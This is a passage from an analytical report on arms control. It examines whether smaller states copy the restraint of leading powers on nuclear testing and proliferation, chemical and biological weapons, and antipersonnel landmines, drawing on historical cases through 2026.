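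American pressure was the main reason for South Korea's restraint, and it worked because South Korea depended on American protection. The United States did not set an example, since it kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until 1991. When South Korean officials complained of unfair treatment, they compared their country with Japan, another American ally, and Sneider answered that Japan did not border North Korea.

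Taiwan's case shows that ratifying a treaty does not guarantee restraint. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* reports that a CIA estimate linked China's nuclear test to Taiwan's decision to found the institute that housed its first weapons programme. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, but two years later American intelligence believed that it intended to develop the ability to make a bomb.

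Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, describes repeated American protests and Taiwanese promises. In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister told visiting American experts that Taiwan had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. In 1976 Washington believed it had conclusive evidence that Taiwan was secretly seeking reprocessing technology, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop. Inspectors found more suspicious work in 1977, and Chiang accepted American demands to redirect the research. In 1978 inspectors saw signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Chiang made another pledge but complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist disappeared with his family, American officials found another forbidden facility, and Washington made Taiwan close its research reactor.

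Chiang could complain but not refuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that Taiwan was about to lose American diplomatic recognition and would still need American weapons and protection afterwards. Each round of pressure worked for a while, but the repeated attempts suggest that Taiwanese officials complied without accepting the norm. This was coercion without much socialisation, if the test is whether restraint outlasts pressure, as Ikenberry and Kupchan's theory implies.

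### Restraint without an alliance

Sweden came close to building a bomb in the 1950s and had no formal ally to stop it. Its supreme commander publicly backed nuclear weapons in 1954, for use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept the party together by postponing a decision while allowing research on protection against nuclear attack, some of which was also useful for making a weapon. During the delay, officers began to worry that a bomb would take money from aircraft and conventional forces, and public support fell. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

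Sweden decided not to build nuclear weapons mainly because of a domestic argument about cost, morality and military usefulness. Two American influences also contributed. American officials discouraged the Swedes, partly by offering reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, and many Swedish planners assumed that American nuclear weapons would deter an attack on Sweden even without an alliance. The superpowers were rapidly building up their arsenals at the time, so Sweden was not following their example.

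Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals that rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Both were developing uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and each had reason to wonder what the other intended. American pressure had limited effect. President Carter, for example, tried and failed to stop West Germany from selling Brazil a large package of nuclear technology.

Argentina and Brazil reassured each other in stages. Their military rulers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, including sites that had been secret. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

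This was the stag hunt described in the previous section, and it ended unusually well. The visits made each side more confident that the other would hold back, and neither then wanted a bomb badly enough to cheat. Their restraint came almost entirely from local interests. However, Argentina and Brazil were easier to reconcile than most rivals, because they had not fought each other since the 1850s and their new civilian governments both wanted to bring their armed forces under control.

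South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. It abandoned the test, but went on to build six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling soon after taking office in 1989, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991.

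De Klerk later explained that the threat had receded. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under a 1988 settlement, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. Critics suspected that the government also did not want a Black majority government to inherit the bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union were cutting their own arsenals by then, which set an example of a kind. But they contributed more by helping to settle the war in Angola, which removed a reason for South Africa to have the bomb.

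Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons is the one most often described as a sale. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had already declared that it intended to be free of nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster, but its parliament hesitated as relations with Russia worsened. The United States and Russia jointly pressed Ukraine to give up the warheads, and in January 1994 they agreed to provide reactor fuel, American money and debt relief in exchange.

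Ukraine had wanted a security guarantee, but in December 1994 it received only an assurance. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but did not commit to defend them. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine gave up the weapons mainly because of pressure and payment. The arms cuts between the leading powers mattered chiefly because Russia would not bring a treaty on them into force until Ukraine joined the NPT.

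### From China to India to Pakistan

India lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. In the mid-1960s, Indian diplomats sought a security guarantee from the existing nuclear powers but found none that satisfied them. The NPT then recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, while India could join only by forgoing nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, and in 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

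Pakistan's nuclear programme was a response both to the Indian bomb and to Pakistan's defeat in 1971, when India helped its eastern half become Bangladesh. By most accounts, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the programme in January 1972, more than two years before India's nuclear test made it more urgent. Pakistan later offered several times to join the NPT if India did. India declined because such a deal would have let China keep its weapons.

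Each state in this chain was planning against a stronger neighbour and, as the competition route predicts, watched that neighbour more closely than it watched Washington or Moscow. Officials saw a similar risk in Korea. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* warned Kissinger that a South Korean reprocessing plant would lead North Korea to press its allies for the same capability.

American pressure on Pakistan failed largely because Washington kept needing Pakistan's help with other matters. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the nuclear programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and American aid soon resumed on a large scale because Pakistan was the main route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Washington cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan could make a bomb. Burr contrasts Taiwan, where the United States, as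 its protector, could send in its own inspectors, with India and Pakistan, whose programmes the United States could not redirect.

Israel began its programme in the late 1950s with French help. Its neighbours did not accept its existence, and it had no formal alliance with the United States. President Kennedy pressed for inspections of the reactor at Dimona, and Americans visited it during the 1960s, but the project continued. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding under which Washington stopped urging Israel to join the NPT and Israel kept quiet about its weapons. Israel has never acknowledged having them or testing one. American pressure seems to have limited what Israel said about its weapons and perhaps discouraged it from testing them, but not to have limited what it built.

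Scheinman concludes that security concerns best explain the known cases of proliferation, with prestige and political survival as additional motives. North Korea's record supports this conclusion and includes a nearly direct test of restraint by a leading power.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it reactors. In late 1991 the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. A few weeks later the two Koreas signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and North Korea accepted inspections. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two promised reactors, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American restraint may have helped to bring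 about the 1992 declaration, and the promise of fuel and reactors did pause plutonium production, but neither removed North Korea's wish for a weapon against a much stronger enemy.

### Testing

The leading powers did accept limits on their own nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, which limited what they gave up. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban could even increase the American lead, since the United States was better at underground testing. Cameron points out that the ban also made it harder for signatories without a bomb to develop one.

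More than a hundred other states signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within months, though hardly any of them had nuclear weapons to test. France and China, which did, refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground. This is consistent with a norm against atmospheric testing, but they may also have chosen underground tests because these keep fallout off a country's own people and reveal less about a bomb's design.

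The powers stopped altogether in the 1990s. Their last declared tests came in the following order:

| State | Last declared test | Position on the 1996 treaty banning all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
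| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |

France and China eventually stopped testing, as the larger nuclear powers had, but only after finishing the tests they thought they needed. France ended its own pause to carry out a final series in 1995 and 1996, despite protests around the world.

India moved away from restraint. It blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the Geneva talks in 1996, objecting that the five recognised nuclear states would keep their arsenals and that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. American satellites had detected Indian test preparations in late 1995, and diplomatic pressure had persuaded the government to stop. In May 1998 a new government hid its preparations better and tested five devices. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that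 India had a nuclear-armed China on its border and that China had helped to arm Pakistan.

Clinton then tried to dissuade Pakistan by offering to lift sanctions and release fighter aircraft whose delivery the United States had blocked, but Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosions. All five recognised nuclear states had already stopped testing when India tested, so India's decision alone disproves the claim that smaller states always follow. Pakistan's response also shows that restraint by five distant or stronger powers counted for little against a rival's tests.

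The moratoriums that followed are better evidence for the weak form. India announced a halt to testing within weeks, Pakistan did the same, and both have kept to it for 28 years without signing the treaty. By not testing again, India gave up a real chance to improve its weapons. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended power and that the country needed to test again. The government rejected this, but a state that wanted a more reliable weapon would have had a reason to resume testing.

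Several motives probably kept India and Pakistan from testing again after 1998. Both faced sanctions that year, and each knew that the other would respond to a new test with its own. India later gained access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology under an agreement with the United States, which Washington could end if India tested. Because the five powers had paused their own testing, India and Pakistan could show responsibility in a recognised way by doing the same, and any new test would be more conspicuous. The five powers' example therefore probably helped, but the fear of a rival's response and of losing trade seems to have mattered more. North Korea, already isolated and heavily sanctioned, carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

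By late 2026 even the leading powers' restraint was in doubt. The CTBT had 188 signatures (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026), and a 179th ratification had been reported (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026). The treaty still has no legal force because it lacks ratification from nine required states, including the United States, China and Russia. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the order went to the wrong department and could have meant testing missiles instead of warheads.

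The United States has since accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could examine such a site only if the test-ban treaty were in force. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that testing might resume somewhere and that Russia would respond if it did (Moskva 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026).

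Specialists expect a return to nuclear testing to spread much faster than the moratorium did. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that they expect other countries to follow the United States if it resumed testing, and to use the chance to catch up with its nuclear knowledge. This is a forecast, but the reasoning is sound, because a country that has tested less has more to learn from its next explosion. Some countries may therefore already want to test, and an American test would give them an excuse.

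### Arsenals and the treaty in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear states have held such a dialogue since 2010 without concrete results, and that no negotiations on limits have begun. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also been pushing for American and Chinese officials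 to visit each other's nuclear sites.

The United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on nuclear weapons for the first time in more than fifty years. If such limits had been holding smaller states back, some should now start to reconsider going without nuclear weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees a potential drift in that direction in Japan and South Korea. But both are near a nuclear-armed North Korea and depend on American protection, so either could reconsider for reasons unrelated to New START.

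NPT members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the failure disastrous for the treaty regime. Members disagreed about several matters, but a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

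Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional issue, a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015 and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant in 2022. Slow disarmament by the nuclear powers has caused resentment for decades, and Scheinman finds that states have withheld support for stricter controls because of it. But he finds no direct evidence that progress or setbacks in arms control have changed whether states seek nuclear weapons.

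The attacks on Iran may matter more. RSIS argues that they have strengthened the impression that giving up nuclear weapons brings no real security, and Ukraine's experience suggests the same. Governments that draw this lesson are judging by what happened to other states without nuclear weapons, so a new agreement between Washington and Moscow would do little to reassure them unless it also made such attacks less likely.

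## Chemical weapons: a superpower agreement and its regional holdouts

Chemical weapons are the best historical case for the claim that smaller states follow leading powers in showing restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union, which held by far the largest stocks, agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. A worldwide ban opened for signature less than three years later, and all but four states have joined it. But the dates when states joined, and their reasons for joining, support a more modest version of the claim.

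### A ban on use without the United States

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a response to the gas attacks of the First World War, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. For Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others, it amounted to a mutual promise not to use gas first. They joined with reservations that bound them only toward other members and let them reply in kind if an enemy used gas.

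The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but took half a century to ratify it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, President Truman withdrew it from the Senate in 1947, and the United States did not ratify it until April 1975. Dozens of states had joined by then. President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, but many members had joined long before that, so they were not following his example.

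Joining the Geneva Protocol did not stop states from using gas against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard agent in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Egypt joined in 1928 but appears to have disregarded the protocol when it intervened in Yemen in the 1960s, according to NTI's *Egypt Chemical Overview*. Britain and Germany both had large stocks but did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, which is consistent with the idea that fear of retaliation upholds such limits.

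### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile, whatever the Soviet Union did. His advisers thought that these weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Some also feared that poorer states would learn from American research a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

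Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1968, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that any ban cover chemical weapons as well. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned developing, making and holding biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Some scientists from the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's example did not persuade them, and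 the treaty gave them no way to check whether the Americans were complying.

Some smaller states also signed the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. Iraq signed in 1972 and had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin by 1991. South Africa, a member from 1975, ran a covert programme in the 1980s. Most other members had no biological weapons to give up.

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not resume until 1987, though it kept a large stockpile. The Soviet Union went on producing them for most of that time, and Iraq and Syria built up arsenals. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, observed more generally that unilateral steps towards disarmament do not seem to draw similar concessions from adversaries or friends.

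### The agreement of 1990

Negotiators in Geneva had discussed chemical weapons since 1968 without agreeing on how to verify a ban. In 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty, which the Soviet Union dismissed at once. Three years later it accepted challenge inspections, which a member state must allow when another member suspects it of cheating.

According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Bush Challenges USSR on Chemical Arms*, President Bush offered in September 1989 to cut the US stock of chemical weapons by 80 per cent if the Soviet Union came down to the same level. The United States would destroy the rest within ten years once every state able to make chemical weapons had signed a ban. In June 1990 Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. These were very large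 cuts. Russia later declared more than 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,000, according to Dawn's *N. Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban*.

The agreement was meant partly to help discourage smaller nations from stockpiling and using chemical weapons, according to HISTORY.com's *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production* (2010). *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called the agreement a "clear signal" to the other negotiating states that the time had come to conclude a global treaty.

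The superpowers still meant to keep some chemical weapons until other states gave theirs up, which looked to many governments like a second Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bush removed this obstacle in May 1991, after the Gulf War had renewed fears of an Iraqi gas attack. His *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) announced that the United States would destroy all its stocks within ten years of the chemical weapons treaty taking effect and would give up even the right to retaliate with gas.

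Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, after more than twenty years of talks but only 16 months after Bush's announcement, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, including in retaliation, and requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, complained that Bush's concession and a weaker American position on inspections had put the talks "on the fast track". Restraint by the leading powers therefore probably hastened the treaty, although the end of the Cold War and the shock of Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s also pushed governments toward it.

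### The order of ratification

Many states ratified the treaty before either superpower did. It needed 65 ratifications to take effect and reached that number on 31 October 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's list of dates. Germany, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and India were among the 65. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, after 75 other states and four days before the treaty took effect. Russia ratified that November.

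These governments had seen the superpowers sign the treaty and promise to disarm, but did not wait for either to be legally bound or to finish destroying its weapons. The bilateral agreement of 1990 never took effect. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, by which time nearly every other state had joined the treaty.

Smaller states also put pressure on the United States. Once 65 of them had ratified the treaty, it was going to take effect whether or not the United States joined. Its limits on trade with non-members would have hurt American chemical companies, which lobbied the Senate to approve it. Eleven other states, including China and South Korea, ratified on the same day as the United States or in the next three days. Some may have been waiting for the Senate's vote, but they also faced a deadline for becoming founding members.

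### Other reasons to join

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention has the same rules for every member. The Conference on Disarmament (1992), the Geneva forum that negotiated it, stressed that the draft was "non-discriminatory". Inspectors visit civilian chemical plants in rich and poor countries alike, and they can take samples that may reveal traces of a nerve agent, whereas software leaves no such evidence. The rules are slightly less equal in practice, because American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

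From 2000, treaty members could no longer sell non-members a class of chemicals that have commercial uses but can also go into weapons. Bush had proposed trade limits of this kind in 1991, to give members "tangible benefits" and impose "significant penalties" on states that failed to support the treaty. Even when its own restraint was most generous, the United States planned to back its example with trade pressure.

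Article XI also promised members access to chemicals and technology for peaceful purposes. Zanders and French argue that this may have been the only reason to join for many developing countries that neither had nor feared chemical weapons. Cameroon and Kenya, for instance, strongly linked the convention to their economic development, and both ratified early. The benefit was smaller than such states had hoped, because the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, kept its own controls on sales to the convention's members as well as to non-members. The group had formed in 1985, after it emerged that Iraq had acquired its ability to make chemical weapons mostly from Western companies.

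Finally, chemical weapons had lost much of their military value to the superpowers. In the late 1940s American planners wanted nerve agents to help stop a massed Soviet attack, but by the mid-1950s small nuclear weapons and better conventional ones could do this. According to Zanders and French, by the 1970s and 1980s the main American argument for new chemical weapons was that they would deter the Soviet Union from using its own. They call this functional equivalence, meaning that each side gives the weapon a similar role. Both sides can therefore give it up together without losing anything else, much as in the stag hunt.

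### States with stocks to destroy

Six smaller states have admitted to having chemical weapons when they joined or afterwards. Walker lists five of them, and Syria followed in 2013.

| State | Joined | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1994 | Declared a small, old stock only years after joining |
| India | 1996 | Had renounced the weapon jointly with Pakistan in 1992 |
| South Korea | 1997 | Had American protection; North Korea stayed out |
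| Libya | 2004 | Was seeking an end to sanctions and isolation |
| Iraq | 2009 | UN inspectors had destroyed most of its stock in the 1990s |
| Syria | 2013 | Faced the threat of American air strikes |

Defeat, sanctions or the threat of force better explain why Iraq, Libya and Syria agreed to give up chemical weapons than the superpowers' example does. South Korea is stronger evidence that restraint spreads. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention three days after the United States and destroyed its stock, although North Korea, its main enemy, is widely believed to have thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. However, South Korea could count on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter a gas attack, and few other states with a chemically armed enemy next door have that protection.

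### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons in August 1992, just before negotiators finished the convention. India ratified in September 1996, before Pakistan and all three of today's leading powers. In 1997 it declared that it had chemical weapons after all, about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, which it finished destroying in 2009.

India's admission that it had chemical weapons could easily have kept Pakistan out of the convention. In 1996, before that admission, a Pakistani brigadier had already called for a chemical arsenal for retaliation. But Pakistan ratified the convention in October 1997. Zanders and French credit the joint declaration, which assured each government that the other would not seek an advantage from these weapons. The convention must also have helped, since it placed India's stock under inspection and required India to destroy it.

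By then, India and Pakistan could also both make nuclear weapons, so neither needed gas as a deterrent. They had shared restraint on chemical weapons, but they tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. Their rivalry had not eased in the meantime, so they probably treated the two kinds of weapon differently because each valued nuclear weapons more.

Iran joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997, although Iraq, which had gassed Iranian troops, was still outside it. But UN inspectors had by then destroyed most of Iraq's known chemical weapons, so Iran was giving up less than it would have been ten years earlier.

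### Egypt and Israel

Egypt took an active part in negotiating the convention and carried out a trial inspection in 1990. It then refused to sign unless Israel, which has nuclear weapons but does not acknowledge them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. The Forward's *Israel Won't Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say* reports Israel's position that its neighbours must ratify first.

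Egypt is therefore waiting for Israel to give up nuclear weapons, while Israel is waiting for its neighbours to give up chemical ones. Egypt could offer to sign if Israel ratified, but it would then lose a bargaining chip and any chemical deterrent it has, while Israel kept its nuclear weapons. Israel regards those weapons as a last resort against destruction by any combination of enemies, including distant ones such as Iran, so an Egyptian promise to give up chemical weapons would not persuade Israel to give up its nuclear ones. In Zanders and French's terms, chemical and nuclear weapons have no functional equivalence.

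American and Russian disarmament did not affect either country's calculation, because neither Egypt nor Israel had built its policy around the superpowers' chemical weapons. NTI reports that Egypt is generally believed to have begun its chemical programme in response to Israel's nuclear one. Egypt signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but, according to NTI's *Egypt Biological Overview*, has refused to ratify it, also because of concerns over Israel's nuclear arsenal.

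Egypt tried to get other states to refuse too. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, says that in 1992 Egypt organised an Arab League decision not to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The boycott soon failed. Algeria, Morocco and all the Gulf monarchies signed in early 1993, and Jordan joined in 1997, after making peace with Israel. Every member of the league except Egypt now belongs to the convention.

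In 2006 the head of the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rejected regional conflict as an excuse for staying out, because so many other states in war zones had joined. But Zanders and French found that Arab states were more willing to join the further they were from the centre of the conflict with Israel. The Gulf monarchies also relied on outside powers for protection and wanted to secure trade for their oil-based economies. Egypt had fought Israel in several wars and did not want to give up what it saw as a counterweight to nuclear weapons.

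### North Korea and South Sudan

The convention had 193 members in August 2025, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Besides Egypt and Israel, only North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. South Sudan seems to be late rather than opposed, since it became independent only in 2011 and sends observers to OPCW meetings.

North Korea does not answer the OPCW's letters or invitations. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions for its nuclear programme, so the convention's trade limits add little pressure, and South Korea's disarmament has not led it to disarm. Almost every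 state has joined the convention, but it does not include North Korea, the likeliest user of gas in a Korean war, or Egypt and Israel, two of the main adversaries in past Arab-Israeli wars.

### Use, cheating and enforcement

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol for half a century when it began using gas against Iran in 1983. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were also parties. Iraq gassed Iranian troops repeatedly over five years, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja. The UN Security Council objected but imposed no penalty. American officials, who did not want Iran to win, gave Iraq battlefield intelligence even though they knew it was using gas.

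The lack of punishment matters because a leading power can respect a limit itself and still weaken it by tolerating a violation elsewhere. For most of the war, Iran had few means of retaliating with chemical weapons, so Iraq had little reason to hold back. The Press' *Reagan plea on chemical pact* (1988) reported that in September 1988, after a ceasefire, President Reagan asked the UN General Assembly to reaffirm the protocol.

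Syria stayed outside the convention for its first twenty years and, like Egypt, cited Israel as the reason. In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American intelligence estimates, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria agreed to join the convention and hand over its stock under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). This fits the collusion theory better than leadership by example, because President Bashar al-Assad had held out through years of American and Russian disarmament but agreed within weeks to a joint demand backed by a threat of force.

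The change did not last. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, and its forces later used sarin and chlorine. American air strikes in 2017, and American, British and French strikes in 2018, did not bring full compliance. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, so the two powers were no longer pressing it together. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state.

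Syria began to really cooperate only after Assad's overthrow in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general reported in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open in March, and that more than 100 sites might have had links to the programme. In January, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them, reportedly to a scrapyard. The same month, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of gas on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

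The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In August, inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs found in May, the first such destruction since 2014. In early November, they identified what may be more equipment from the old programme (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria's restraint came from a change of government rather than the old government gradually accepting the norm.

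Russia's own record is now in doubt. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve-agent attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in some frogs. Russia denies both charges. The OPCW has also found CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, but it has not said who used it.

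The OPCW can investigate who carried out a chemical attack in Syria because its members gave it that task in 2018. To do so elsewhere, it needs a new decision from them. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war, which the army denies. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

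## Landmines: a ban led by smaller states

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, and it can stay live in the ground for decades. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning these mines, but the United States, Russia and China refused to sign. Smaller states clearly did not need the leading powers to join them before giving up a weapon that nearly every army had used. However, the United States had stopped exporting mines five years earlier, and other states copied that more modest step.

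### The export moratorium of 1992

In October 1992 President Bush signed a defence bill that halted American exports of antipersonnel mines for one year. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans had added the clause, working with a Vietnam veterans' group that fitted artificial limbs in Cambodia. They hoped other exporters would also stop. Congress extended the moratorium the following year, after a 100 to 0 Senate vote, and has kept it in force since.

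France announced in February 1993 that it would not export mines. That December the UN General Assembly adopted an American proposal calling on all states to stop exporting them. Within about three years some thirty governments had announced export moratoria, including Israel, South Korea and Russia, though Russia's covered only the mines most dangerous to civilians. India and Pakistan later stopped exports too.

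Other countries' export moratoria followed the American one, which is consistent with diffusion from a leading power, but American diplomats were also asking for them, so the example did not work alone. Some governments also gave up little. France said it had sold no mines abroad since the mid-1980s, and American sales had shrunk as well. Italy, once among the largest exporters, had more to lose, but its parliament acted in 1994 after a domestic campaign that included workers from a mine factory.

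The best evidence of American influence may be that Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea all ended up with roughly the same policy as the United States, selling no mines abroad but keeping them for their own forces. They may have copied Washington, or they may have separately noticed that an export ban takes nothing away from a country's own army.

### The Ottawa treaty

In 1994, every state still regarded landmines as legal, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). In March 1995, Belgium became the first to ban them completely in its own law. Talks in the CCW, the Geneva forum that decides by consensus, produced tighter rules in May 1996 but no ban, because the states that relied on mines could block one.

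That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a strategy of working with campaigners, building a coalition of like-minded small and middle powers, and deliberately bypassing the UN's consensus process. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the negotiations in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority outvote the rest.

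In 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of landmines. But the Pentagon wanted an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that it scattered among anti-tank mines to protect them. The United States brought these conditions to the Oslo negotiations, the other governments refused them, and Clinton announced that he would not sign. Smaller states gave up a leading power's participation rather than accept a weaker treaty.

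Members of the treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot exempt themselves from any clause. Anti-tank mines remain legal. The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. The United States refused to join, but its allies did not follow its example, and after Poland ratified in 2012 it was the only NATO member outside the treaty.

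### Why it could work without the great powers

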